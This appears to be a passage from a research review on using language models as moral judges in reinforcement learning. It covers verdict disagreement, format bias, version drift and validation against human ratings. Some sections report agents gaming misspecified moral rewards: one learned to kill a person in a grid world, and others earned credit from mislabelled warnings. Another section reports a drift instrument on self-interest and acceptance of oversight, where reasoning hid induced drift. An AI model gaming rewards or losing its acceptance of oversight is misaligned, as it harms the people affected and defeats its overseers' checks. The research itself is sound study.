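When the four models in the Reddit study judged the original dilemmas, each pair agreed on 63% to 77% of them, with kappas from 0.32 to 0.62. Switching models changed 29% of the verdicts on average, compared with 24% when the model stayed the same and the story's viewpoint changed.

The format of the question also mattered. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the verdict first, asked for the explanation first, or put the same instructions in the system message, which sets general instructions for a conversation. On 1,200 texts, verdicts agreed between formats only 67.6% of the time (kappa 0.55). This suggests that the format matters even more than the model, but the two effects were measured on different samples. The researchers chose the 1,200 texts so that four verdicts were equally common, whereas more than half the verdicts in the full dataset blamed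 the other party. Those verdicts were the most stable, so a representative sample would probably show a smaller effect of format.

All four models received the same wording, so differences in wording did not cause their 29% disagreement. Some of that disagreement may still be specific to the wording used. On 100 unedited texts, moving the instructions into the system message changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's, so a comparison of the two models might give different results in the two formats.

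A new wording can also shift several models' verdicts in the same direction without changing how the models compare. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested eight models on 18 dilemmas in Korean and English. The language shifted the probability of a choice by about 0.20 on average, but the choices of Anthropic's Opus were still less one-sided than those of its smaller Haiku in both languages.

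Estimates of the effect of wording vary widely. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports on a simulated trading agent with an opportunity for insider trading. Changing names, formatting and wording, but not the decision the agent faced, moved the violation rate by about 71 percentage points in two models. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), decisions in moral scenarios had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of only 2.5% across five versions of a prompt. The first study used a single scenario, which may have been a close call for those models, while the second averaged over many. An average can also stay the same when individual verdicts, which are used as rewards, flip in both directions.

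### Inside a yes-or-no verdict

A model's moral choices can change when the form of the question changes. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas, each with two defensible actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same action 96.1% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the options. It chose the same action in only 82.7% of cases across all four question formats, including two that asked whether one action was better than the other.

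Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, worked out where such inconsistencies come from. A model that answers yes to "Do you approve?" should answer no to "Do you oppose?". Suppose a model says yes to the approval question in 70% of trials and yes to the opposition question in 60%. It endorses the action 70% of the time when "yes" means endorsement (p₊), but only 40% of the time when "no" does (p₋). Huang separates the model's view from the effect of the format:

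stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1, and bias = p₊ − p₋.

Here the stance is 0.1, slightly in favour of the action, and the bias is 0.3 towards "yes". Both measures run from −1 to 1.

The bias could be a preference for the word "yes", for the option printed first, or for giving an affirmative verdict however it is worded. Huang distinguished these by also varying the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The experiment covered 20 dilemmas and ten models in 23 configurations, with 1.35 million trials.

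Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias, −0.91. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the option printed last accounted for −0.21. Printing "no" first would reverse the effect of position and leave a bias of −0.49. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had an apparent bias of −0.08, indistinguishable from zero. With neutral labels, however, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, the largest such preference in the study. An opposing preference for the word "no" may have hidden this in the ordinary format.

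A simple test with reversed questions would therefore have ranked Sonnet worst and Luna among the best. To cancel a preference for affirmative verdicts, a developer also has to ask the opposite question and average the results, because changing the labels and their order does not remove it.

This kind of bias can affect training, because it does not shift every answer's score equally. In Huang's model, the probability of endorsement is

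p± = σ((θ ± m) / s),

where σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's stance, m is the pull of the format and s is how gradually the verdict changes with the stance. If m and s are both 0.2 and the model is undecided (θ = 0), the two forms of the question give 73% and 27%. If the model is fully in favour (θ = 1), they give 99.8% and 98.2%. The format mainly changes the scores in close cases, so standardisation does not remove its effect.

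Huang's remedy was to let the model state its decision in its own words and have another model record it. Two models from different families recorded the same result for 99.3% of the responses and never recorded opposite decisions. The resulting stances also correlated well with those from numerical ratings (the median correlation across configurations was 0.87).

Free text worked much less well for van Nuenen and Sachdeva. When they removed the instructions and gave the models only the dilemma, more than half the verdicts differed from those in the structured formats. The share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many responses offered advice without a verdict. Free text probably worked better for Huang because that prompt still asked the model to decide between two courses of action.

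### Which cases models disagree about

An overall agreement figure can hide a small group of cases on which models hardly agree. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to models from five companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Agreement (alpha) was 0.78 overall. All five models agreed on 79 scenarios, but alpha on the other 21 was 0.08, close to chance, partly because Madur selected those 21 for their disagreement. On average, 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed on these scenarios. A four-to-one split leaves six agreeing pairs and a three-to-two split leaves four, so in about 15 of the 21 scenarios one model disagreed with the other four.

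How far models disagree also depends on what the cases are about. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), five models annotated several moral dimensions, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.72 for care and harm but 0.44 for purity. A test mostly about harm would therefore make the same models look more alike than a test about purity.

*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied judgements of tact using a game in which players act as a human resources officer and write delicate emails, which a language model passes or fails. Across many pairs of judge models, alpha tended to rise with model size, reaching about 0.5 for the most capable pairs.

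Most of the large disagreements over how to rank the emails were between weaker and stronger models. In one scenario, the player has to refuse a new employee a private office. Weaker models preferred emails that reminded him of his higher salary, but stronger models disliked them. The researchers agree with the stronger models and call the reminder tactless. The weaker models may have missed its implication, or they may have valued directness more. In either case, a developer who used a small model as the judge to save money would reward different emails. The growing agreement among large models doesn't prove that they are right, since they may share the same biases.

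### Agreement on rankings

Judges can rank models almost identically while disagreeing about individual answers. In *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), four judges used official rubrics to score 23 models on 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judicial posts. The four resulting rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they show no agreement.

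The judges agreed less on the scores themselves. The top model averaged 6.45 out of 10 with one judge and 7.43 with another. Rankings and correlations don't reflect this difference, but it affects which answers reach a pass mark. *BenGER* (2026) points out that, when grading German legal answers, a judge that is always stricter than human graders can correlate highly with them and still disagree about who passes.

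Averaging also hides disagreement about individual answers. Suppose two judges' scores for an answer typically differ by two points, in random directions. Over 74 questions, the typical difference between their averages shrinks to 2/√74, or about 0.23 points. The best and worst models in *Magis-Bench* were more than five points apart, so a 0.23-point difference would hardly affect the ranking. Pires and colleagues do not report how well the judges agreed on individual answers.

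The answers in a GRPO group all come from one policy and are often similar in quality, so a near-perfect W for 23 very different models is weak evidence that two judges would reinforce the same answer.

### Separating model, prompt, case and repeat

To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the models, researchers can have every model judge every case under every prompt, several times. Generalizability theory, a statistical method long used in educational testing, then divides the variation in scores among these sources. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates it with simulated ratings of how appropriate 120 written requests are, using three models, four prompts and five repeats:

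| Source of variation | What it means for a judge | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Some cases score higher with every model and prompt | 1.089 |
| Model | One model is stricter than another | 0.077 |
| Prompt | One wording lowers all scores | 0.053 |
| Case × model | Models put the cases in different orders | 0.154 |
| Case × prompt | Wordings put the cases in different orders | 0.052 |
| Model × prompt | A wording makes one model stricter but not another | 0.009 |
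| Case × model × prompt | A wording changes the order for one model only | 0.072 |
| Repeat | Noise and anything unexplained | 0.108 |

Suppose two models score each case once with the same prompt. Three sources of variance can make them order the cases differently: case × model, case × model × prompt, and repeat. These variances add up to 0.334. Of this total, 46% is a difference between the models that would persist with other wordings and repeats, 22% depends on the wording, and 32% is noise. If the two models had used different prompts, the lasting difference would have made up 40% of the total. These shares come from invented data and don't describe real moral judges, but the same calculation would work for them.

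Agreement between repeats would not have revealed any of this, because alpha across the five repeats was between 0.91 and 0.94 for each combination of model and prompt in the simulation. Repeats are still necessary. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which used three repeats, notes that noise cannot be separated from the three-way effect with only one run per combination.

The prompts should differ in wording but express the same rule. If one version adds a criterion, the comparison also measures the effect of that criterion. Including many models also helps, although this is often impractical. In Kishore's simulation, which included only three models, the 95% interval for the variance in strictness ran from 0.020 to 4.136.

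The Reddit study varied the model, the prompt and the case, but it repeated only the original version of each dilemma, so its flip rates cannot be divided in this way. For a study of rewards, the best cases would be groups of answers that the policy wrote to the same request. The case × model variance within those groups would show how differently the judges rank the answers that GRPO compares.

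## Changes between versions and settings of the same model

The moral judgements used as rewards can change even when a developer stays with one model. The company that provides the model may release a successor, update the model without changing its name, or retire it. Changing a setting can also alter the judgements, even if the model itself stays the same.

| Change | Training run in progress | Later replication |
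|---|---|---|
| New release | The judge changes if the developer upgrades, or if the name in use always points to the latest version | Possible while the company still offers the old version |
| Silent update behind an unchanged name | The judge changes on a date the developer doesn't know | Uses a different judge under the same name |
| Changed setting, such as the amount of reasoning | The judge changes, sometimes because of a new default | Possible if the developer recorded the setting |
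| Retirement | The run stops or needs a substitute judge | Impossible unless the model's weights are public |

Saved scores don't solve the problem of retirement, because a repeated training run produces new answers that the retired judge never scored.

The effect of a change to the judge depends on when the judge is used. If it labelled pairs for a reward model before training, a later change doesn't affect the run. A change halfway through the labelling mixes two standards in the labels. Suppose one version gives helping in the ambulance example a probability of 0.6 and the next gives it 0.4. If each labels half of the similar pairs, the reward model learns a probability of 0.5, and so a reward gap of zero, although neither version rated the two options equally.

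If the judge scores answers during training, a version change starts moving the policy towards the new version's optimum, and the old version's influence fades as the run continues. A more lenient version also raises the average score, which a developer could mistake for an improvement in the policy. GRPO cancels a uniform difference in strictness only if one version scores the whole group. During a gradual rollout, one version might give two of four equally good answers a 6, while another gives the other two a 7. Their advantages would be −1, −1, 1 and 1, so training would favour two of the answers only because of which version scored them.

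### New releases

Anthropic's Sonnet models differed greatly as judges from one release to the next. In Huang's tests without reasoning, the apparent yes-no bias was −0.91 for Sonnet 4.5, −0.27 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.07 for Sonnet 5. A developer who kept the same yes-or-no prompt through both upgrades would have gone from a judge that leaned heavily towards "no" to one that seemed almost unbiased. However, Sonnet 5 also had a separate bias that the two earlier models lacked, a preference of 0.26 for affirmative verdicts.

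Moral values can also shift between versions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study by Naser (2026) that traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan notes that this study and similar ones do not report how precise their measurements are, so it is unclear how small a shift they could have detected. *The Moving Target* did include a no-drift baseline. It covers three successive generations of four open model families on five trust-related benchmarks, and the average change between neighbouring generations was well above that baseline.

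A newer judge isn't necessarily closer to people's views. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models relied on different moral foundations from one another and from a nationally representative human sample, and that these differences grew with the models' capabilities.

### Updates behind an unchanged name

Programs usually reach a company's models through an interface (API) in which each request names the model. Some names always point to the latest version. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these, gpt-5-chat-latest, twice, two months apart. Another language model played the user in 20-turn conversations about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience. Graders recorded harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. The balance between the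 two reversed between the tests. The study measured how ChatGPT-5 treats a user, not how it judges behaviour, but a developer using that name for a judge would have had no warning of the change.

A date in a model's name is supposed to prevent such changes, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, June 2026) reports a reversal under the name gpt-4o-2024-08-06. In the audit, an agent chose among 11 prompts for a language model, such as one asking it to work step by step or one asking for analogies. GPT-4o compared each answer with one written under a fixed baseline prompt. A win made the agent more likely to choose that prompt again, and a loss made it less likely. GPT-4o's verdicts acted as a reward, although the language model's weights stayed the same.

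Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on text tasks carried over to visual tasks, which the agent received as text descriptions. The measure, called coupling, is

γ = ‖w_T→V − w_V‖ / ‖w_V‖,

where w_V lists the prompts' final weights after visual tasks alone, and w_T→V lists them after text tasks followed by visual ones. Zero means that the earlier training left no trace. In May 2026 the average over eight runs was 1.176, with values from 0.74 to 1.74. In June the same protocol gave exactly zero in all eight runs.

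Liu checked that the protocol and the model name were identical and concluded that an unannounced update was the only plausible explanation. A permutation test, which reshuffles the runs between the two months, showed that chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 times. The test doesn't identify the cause, though, and several details suggest that it wasn't an update.

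The GPT-4o result of exactly zero seems at least as likely to come from a fault in the experimental set-up as from a change in the model. The agent picks its prompts partly at random, so two different training histories should end with different weights even if the evaluator has no preferences. In Liu's baseline, an evaluator that answered at random still produced clearly unequal weights. Identical weights are easier to explain if they never changed during training, for example because the evaluator's replies were missing or unreadable. Liu excluded another GPT-4o result, an accuracy of zero, as a data artefact. Exact zeros also made up 83% of one set of runs with an Alibaba model as evaluator and 97% of the runs in which a DeepSeek model judged its own answers.

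Another possible cause is that api2d, the intermediary that handled the requests, changed how it processed them. On 27 June, Liu repeated the experiment through a different service, DMXAPI, and coupling returned to about 1.0 to 1.25. If OpenAI had updated the model, it must have reversed the update within weeks, or the update must have reached only some routes. Liu calls this rerun an official API replication in one passage but says in another that no such replication was attempted.

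The audit shows that a result obtained under one model name can disappear within a month, but it doesn't establish that the provider changed the model without announcing it. If unreadable replies were the cause and a program gave each of them the same default score, a model trained with GRPO would have learned nothing until someone noticed the problem.

Huang provides better evidence that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but that it may change the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and samples the answers. It describes the effects of these changes as minor. Huang compared 768 matched trials of Sonnet 4.6 from June and August 2026, seven weeks apart. Without reasoning, the model's bias towards one answer position roughly halved, from −0.176 to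 −0.091, while the bias measured with reversed questions stayed at −0.273. The model also began refusing two dilemmas about veterinary care. At the "low" reasoning setting, it reasoned in 59% of the June trials and none of the August trials.

The estimate for position is based on only 11 groups of matched questions, so it is imprecise. Huang also could not determine which part of the service had changed. Still, a developer who tracked only the reversed questions would have concluded that nothing had changed.

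Other models were much more stable. When Huang repeated identical prompts, Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna did so only 85.6% of the time after 3 to 14 days, but probably because its answers vary from one request to the next, not because of drift. Agreement was no higher after about three days (82.5%) than after about 14 (85.7%), and the variations cancelled out, so the model's average stance moved by only 0.001.

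### Instant and thinking modes

Many models can answer at once or reason first, and a developer may turn reasoning off to save money. To see what this does to moral verdicts, Madur put the 100 scenarios described in the previous section to the same five models in both modes. Each model answered every scenario three times per mode, and Madur compared the majority answers. The models also named the ethical framework behind each verdict, such as utilitarianism:

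| Model | Verdict changed | Framework changed | Average reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Some of these changes are noise, because each case was sampled only three times. Even within one model and mode, the three answers disagreed on the verdict in up to seven scenarios and on the framework in 4 to 22. If the verdict varies in seven scenarios, chance alone would reverse the majority verdict in fewer than five of them on average. If the framework varies in 22, chance would change the majority framework in at most about 15 on average, assuming two frameworks compete in each scenario. The verdict changes in DeepSeek and Qwen are therefore probably partly real, but many of the framework changes could be due to chance.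 A change of framework would not affect a reward computed from the verdict alone.

Reasoning also brought the models closer together on the 21 disputed scenarios, raising the average number of agreeing pairs from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. This increase would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Madur ran. If the effect is real, the choice of model matters somewhat less when the models reason before judging.

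Huang found that the "low" setting produced no reasoning in 96.5% of Sonnet 4.6's answers, so the low figure for Claude doesn't show that reasoning has little effect on it. The effect could be large when a model did reason at length, as when Sonnet 4.5's apparent yes-no bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. The same setting name can mean very different amounts of reasoning, so recording the name isn't enough to reproduce a judge.

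How a developer accesses the model can matter as much as its settings. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as through the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI offers that API version specifically for evaluating the chat model. Tools for programmers can also add hidden instructions. By default, Anthropic's command-line tool surrounded each of Huang's questions with 17,766 characters of instructions about software engineering.

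### A calibrated test for drift

Kaplan's October 2026 instrument measures drift in a model's dispositions, its stable tendencies to behave in certain ways. It contains 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model declines resources it doesn't need, and 30 about accepting human oversight, each in six wordings, plus 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. Another language model classifies each answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

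Kaplan measured noise by having every model answer every question twice with nothing changed in between. On self-interest, the two results typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% interval wrongly indicated a difference in two of the 40 combinations of model and setting, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models being tested and little from the model classifying their answers, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier.

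Kaplan then calculated the smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detection. On self-interest, the smallest detectable difference was about three points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, and between 6.5 and 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers varied more. On the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

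To test the instrument on known changes, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The table gives the change in aligned answers about self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice:

| Share of harmful answers | Qwen with reasoning | Qwen without reasoning | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
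| 25% | 0 | −5 | not tested |
| 50% | −1 | −15 | not tested |
| 75% | −1 | −30 | −19 |
| 100% | −12 | −43 | −31 |

At 75%, Qwen had drifted by 30 points without reasoning but seemed unchanged with it. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the drift. A developer who tests a judge with reasoning and then turns reasoning off for training could miss such drift.

The instrument has not yet been tested on companies' own updates, which matter most here. Kaplan tested it only on drift created deliberately in two small open models. The questions are also about the model's own conduct, and its verdicts on the conduct of others could drift differently. Hardware adds further error, since readings of an unmodified model varied by up to three points between server instances.

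### Re-running a fixed set of cases

A developer can apply the same logic to a moral judge by saving a set of cases with their answers and scoring them again later with identical prompts and settings. The answers need to stay the same because, if the policy writes new ones, a change in the policy can look like a change in the judge. Liu cites a method by Li (2026) that uses fixed reference cases to tell the two apart. The method attributed the drift correctly in all 240 of its tests.

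Scoring every case twice on the first day shows how often a model's answers differ even when the version stays the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) took this precaution when they compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two runs of the same version gave different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

Suppose a judge scores 400 cases twice on the first day and reverses 20 verdicts. A month later, 40 verdicts differ from the first round. If 32 changed from immoral to acceptable and 8 the other way, the judge has become more lenient. With noise alone, both directions would be equally likely, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √40, or about 6. The actual difference is 24, almost four times that.

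If the 40 reversals were split evenly, the average verdict would be the same as before, but twice as many verdicts would have changed as on the first day. The judge might now apply a different standard to some cases, or it might have become less consistent. Scoring the cases twice in the later month would help distinguish these, because a less consistent judge would also change more verdicts between those two scorings.

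For GRPO, the saved cases should include groups of answers to the same prompt, as in a comparison of two models. Results for different kinds of cases should also be checked separately. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, for example, Kaplan's overall score did not change, although self-interest and acceptance of oversight had clearly shifted.

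## Checking judges against human moral judgements

Comparing models with one another, or with their own earlier versions, shows how much their moral verdicts differ but not which verdicts to trust. To assess that, researchers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same cases. People also disagree about ethics, so the result depends on who took part and what they were asked.

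### How a validation study works

To check a judge, researchers choose the cases and the people whose judgements will serve as the standard, measure how well those people agree with one another, and then compare the judge's answers with theirs. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) took all of these steps to test whether a language model can recognise unsafe replies to users with psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality.

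Researchers rewrote 16 published descriptions of patients as messages to a chatbot and collected replies from four models. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped them write seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply validates the user's delusion. Two people and three judge models applied every criterion to all 64 replies, for 448 verdicts each. The judge models were different from the four that wrote the replies, because models can favour their own text.

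The kappa between the two people's verdicts was 0.80. They discussed the verdicts they disagreed on and settled on a consensus. Kappa with that consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi K2. A majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of 0.74, slightly below Gemini alone.

Gemini's 0.75 measures its agreement with the consensus, while the human 0.80 measures the two people's agreement with each other. The consensus kept every verdict the two people already shared. If each gave way equally often on the rest, each disagreed with the consensus half as often as with the other person, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.90. A third person who took no part in the discussion would probably score between 0.80 and 0.90 against the consensus, so Gemini was somewhat further from human performance than the difference between 0.75 and 0.80 suggests.

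Two judges can also pass such a test without being interchangeable. Gemini and Qwen both agreed fairly well with the consensus, but the kappa between them was only 0.70.

Agreement also varied widely between criteria, which the overall figures don't show. Gemini agreed perfectly with the consensus on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. The three-judge vote had a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion. One Llama reply, for example, embellished a user's belief in having magical powers by advising them to create a protective barrier against enemies. A reward based on all seven criteria would therefore give a dependable signal about referrals but a weak one about embellishment.

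Another limitation is that the two human raters had no clinical training, although clinicians guided them. The study therefore shows how well the judges matched lay readers applying clinicians' criteria, and clinicians might have given different verdicts.

### What human disagreement does to the score

Suppose 60 out of 100 people approve of helping the user who needs the neighbour's wifi to call an ambulance. Any single verdict can agree with at most 60 of the 100. On a set of such cases, the best possible judge would agree with individual people 60% of the time. A reader who doesn't know how often people agree with each other might think 60% is a poor result.

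Many datasets avoid this ceiling by keeping only the majority's verdict. The label for the ambulance case is then "acceptable", and a judge that approves of helping is correct. But the label would be the same if 99 people had approved. Training a reward model on a label of 0.6 moves the gap between the two scores toward the value of about 0.41 calculated earlier. No finite gap reproduces a label of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart for as long as it continues.

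Majority labels do the most damage when the same people are always in the minority. If the 40 who disapprove belong to one religious community and take a stricter view of consent in every case, a judge that matches every majority label will disagree with that community every time, yet validation would still show perfect agreement. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls the failure to consider minority preferences when ethics requires it "majoritarian collapse". Reporting the judge's agreement with each group separately would reveal the problem, as would comparing the judge's probability for each verdict with the share of people who gave it.

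### What the human judgements are for

Whether disagreement among annotators is an error to remove or information to keep depends on why the developer consults them. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the first, extension, they apply the developer's own standards to cases the developer has no time to judge, so the developer can always overrule them. In the second, they provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the third, they have authority, and their decision counts because of who they are. For example, they might be a random sample of the public acting as a "mini-legislature".

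Coyne's subject is human annotation, but the same distinctions suggest what to compare a judge with:

| Role of the human judgements | Example from Coyne | Suitable comparison for a judge | What disagreement between people means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The developer's own labels | Someone misread the developer's wishes |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | Verdicts from people with relevant knowledge | Someone made a mistake |
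| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat words from popular songs? | The spread of answers in a representative sample | The community is divided |
| Authority | Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? | The decisions of a representative panel | The panel's voting rule has to settle it |

Measures of agreement between annotators suit the first two rows, where everyone aims at the same answer. Coyne considers them unsuitable for the last two, where a low kappa may accurately reflect a divided public. The right way to select annotators also depends on their role. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, it generally preferred annotators who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. This suited the stated aim of extending the researchers' preferences, but in a study of public opinion it would have excluded people who disagreed with the researchers.

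A vague question can lead annotators to take different roles. If they are asked whether an answer is harmless, one may apply company policy, another may give a personal opinion and a third may guess what most people think. Coyne suggests that vague instructions partly explain the low agreement between annotators in many projects. A judge validated on the resulting labels would be compared with a mixture of policy, personal opinion and guesses about what most people think.

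In Constitutional AI, which uses AI feedback, developers choose principles that extend their own preferences. The model then interprets words such as "harmful" in those principles. According to Coyne, it draws on its pretraining text to do this, and that text may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or both. Changing the judge can therefore change how the principles are interpreted, even if their wording stays the same.

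Coyne's account also implies a limit on what validation can achieve in the last row of the table. Even a judge that predicted every decision of a citizens' panel would lack the panel's authority, which comes from how its members were chosen.

People disagree about which row a moral question belongs in. Coyne rules out the evidence role where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. Someone who thinks moral questions have correct answers would treat many of these disagreements as mistakes. Calculating a kappa can't resolve this dispute, because researchers have to take a position on it before they know which people to ask.

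### Human checks on judges that train agents

Few of the studies that train agents on a model's moral verdicts compare those verdicts with people's, and AMULED used hand-written rules instead. *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (Wang, 2024) made the comparison on a small scale. In its experiment, an agent crosses a grid to fetch a key and reach a door, and some squares trigger events such as breaking a vase. GPT-3.5 scored each event from −10 to 10, and the score became part of the reward.

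Wang asked 15 people to rate the five events in the experiments. GPT-3.5's scores matched the human average or fell within the spread of answers for every event except eating in public. GPT-3.5 scored it as eating in a restaurant, whereas some of the people had imagined eating on public transport. This mismatch probably came from the wording and not from a difference in values. Falling within the spread is a lenient standard, because it becomes easier to meet as people disagree more.

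Another experiment showed that reasonable scores for single events can add up to a reward that favours the worse outcome. GPT-3.5 gave −3 to breaking a vase and −10 to killing a person. The agent could reach the door either by breaking ten vases, for a total of −30, or by killing one person, for −10, so killing earned the higher reward. Because the scale stopped at −10, even breaking four vases would have scored worse than killing a person. The survey had covered single events, whereas the agent maximised the sum of their scores. When Wang asked GPT-3.5 to compare the two paths as a whole, it chose breaking the vases. The program then raised the estimated value of the actions on that path, and the agent eventually stopped killing the person.

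Sagar's *Patronus* also used the Jiminy Cricket games. Qwen3-14B labelled each morally significant event in the games by which of five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) it upheld or violated. As in the 2021 study, a program then adjusted the agent's estimates of each action's value.

Qwen's labels were highly repeatable, with average agreement (Gwet's AC1) across three runs ranging from 0.85 to 0.995, depending on the foundation. But when Sagar reviewed 150 of the labels, Sagar judged 70.7% fully correct, 10.0% partly wrong and 19.3% entirely wrong. With so few labels, the 95% interval for the fully correct share is about 63% to 78%. Sagar was also the only rater, and seeing Qwen's labels before judging them may have made agreement more likely.

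One of the errors changed what the agents learned. The game *Enchanter* displays a warning when players try to enter a dangerous area, and Qwen labelled these warnings as acts of care, so agents earned moral credit by triggering them. Of three agents with different moral priorities, the one that triggered the most warnings seemed the most caring. When Sagar excluded *Enchanter*, that agent lost its lead, and nearly all of the trained agents' apparent gain in virtuous behaviour disappeared.

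The agents still behaved less immorally when *Enchanter* was excluded, with 0.02 violations per percentage point of the game completed, compared with 0.06 for an agent with no moral guidance. However, Qwen's labels were used both to guide the agents and to score them, so any violation Qwen missed affected neither the guidance nor the score. The games' original human annotations could have provided a more independent score.

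### Attending to the right things and weighing them correctly

A single agreement score doesn't show why a judge and people differ. A judge may respond to the wrong features of a case, or to the right features too strongly or too weakly. Chun (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Moral Orientation and Calibration*. Forty judges rated 3,032 social media comments from a hate speech dataset, on a scale from −5 (strongly harmful to the group discussed) to 5 (strongly supportive). People had already rated the same comments.

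Chun placed each comment on six moral dimensions, such as care and purity. For each of 50 categories of target, Chun then estimated how strongly each dimension predicted the human ratings and how strongly it predicted each judge's. Writing R for the list of six human weights and C for the judge's, the two measures are

orientation = ½ · (1 + cosine of the angle between R and C),

calibration error = √(average of (C − R)² over the six dimensions).

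Suppose people's ratings depend on care with a weight of 0.6 and on purity with a weight of 0.2. A judge with weights of 0.3 and 0.1 has a perfect orientation of 1, because its weights are in the same proportion as people's, and a calibration error of 0.13. A judge with weights of 0.2 and 0.6 has an orientation of 0.8 and a calibration error of 0.23.

For training with GRPO, the first judge could be as good as one that matched people exactly. Its scores are half as spread out as people's, but GRPO removes that difference when it standardises the scores within each group of answers. The second judge would reinforce different answers from the ones people's scores would reinforce.

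Judges matched people most closely when orientation was high and calibration error was low. Thirteen judges did well on both measures in their median category, but 12 of them had at least one category with poor orientation and low calibration error, where their ratings looked reasonable but depended on the wrong features. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since with 50 categories per judge, a 5% chance of failure in each would produce at least one in 92% of judges. Chance doesn't fully explain the pattern, however, because the commercial models' failures were concentrated in political categories.

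The example also shows that calibration error doesn't measure strength alone. It rises when the direction is wrong, so the second judge has the larger error even though it responds exactly as strongly as people do overall. When R and C point in very different directions, the error can be low only if both sets of weights are small. In some of the categories that Chun singles out, the six dimensions may therefore explain little about anyone's ratings.

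Chun also concludes that the two skills go together in people and are more separable in models. A straight line relating calibration error to orientation was much steeper for people (a slope of −1.32) than for models (−0.27). But the line accounted for 56% of the variation among people and 76% among models, so by that measure the two skills were more closely linked in models.

### Testing whether judges and people change their minds together

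A judge can match people's average rating and still respond differently from them when the facts change. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) tested this by adding an emotion to everyday dilemmas from Reddit. For example, "Buying a purebred puppy" instead of adopting one became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" in one version, while another version began with "Feeling remorse". Seven models rated 4,678 contested situations from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable).

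Positive emotions raised the ratings of six models, by up to 1.21 points, and negative emotions lowered those of five, by up to 1.15. Qwen3-8B had both of the largest shifts. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by only 0.12 with positive emotions and fell by only 0.24 with negative ones. Four people rated 100 of the situations in all three versions, and their average rose from 3.82 to 4.02 with a positive emotion and to 4.07 with a negative one. Saim and Jiang suggest that people took fear or remorse as a sign of extenuating circumstances.

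The human result depends heavily on one person. With a negative emotion, the four people's average ratings changed by −0.26, 0.31, 0.08 and 0.85. Without the last person, the average change would be only 0.04. Models didn't all differ from people either, since negative emotions also slightly raised two models' ratings. There is firmer evidence that some small models react far more strongly to an emotional phrase than larger ones do, so a developer who chose one of these as a judge would reward a different tone than with a larger model.

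Saim and Jiang also cite a 2026 study by Russo and colleagues, which found that models match human moral judgements much less closely when people disagree more with each other. A validation set of mostly clear cases would then overstate how well a judge performs on difficult ones.

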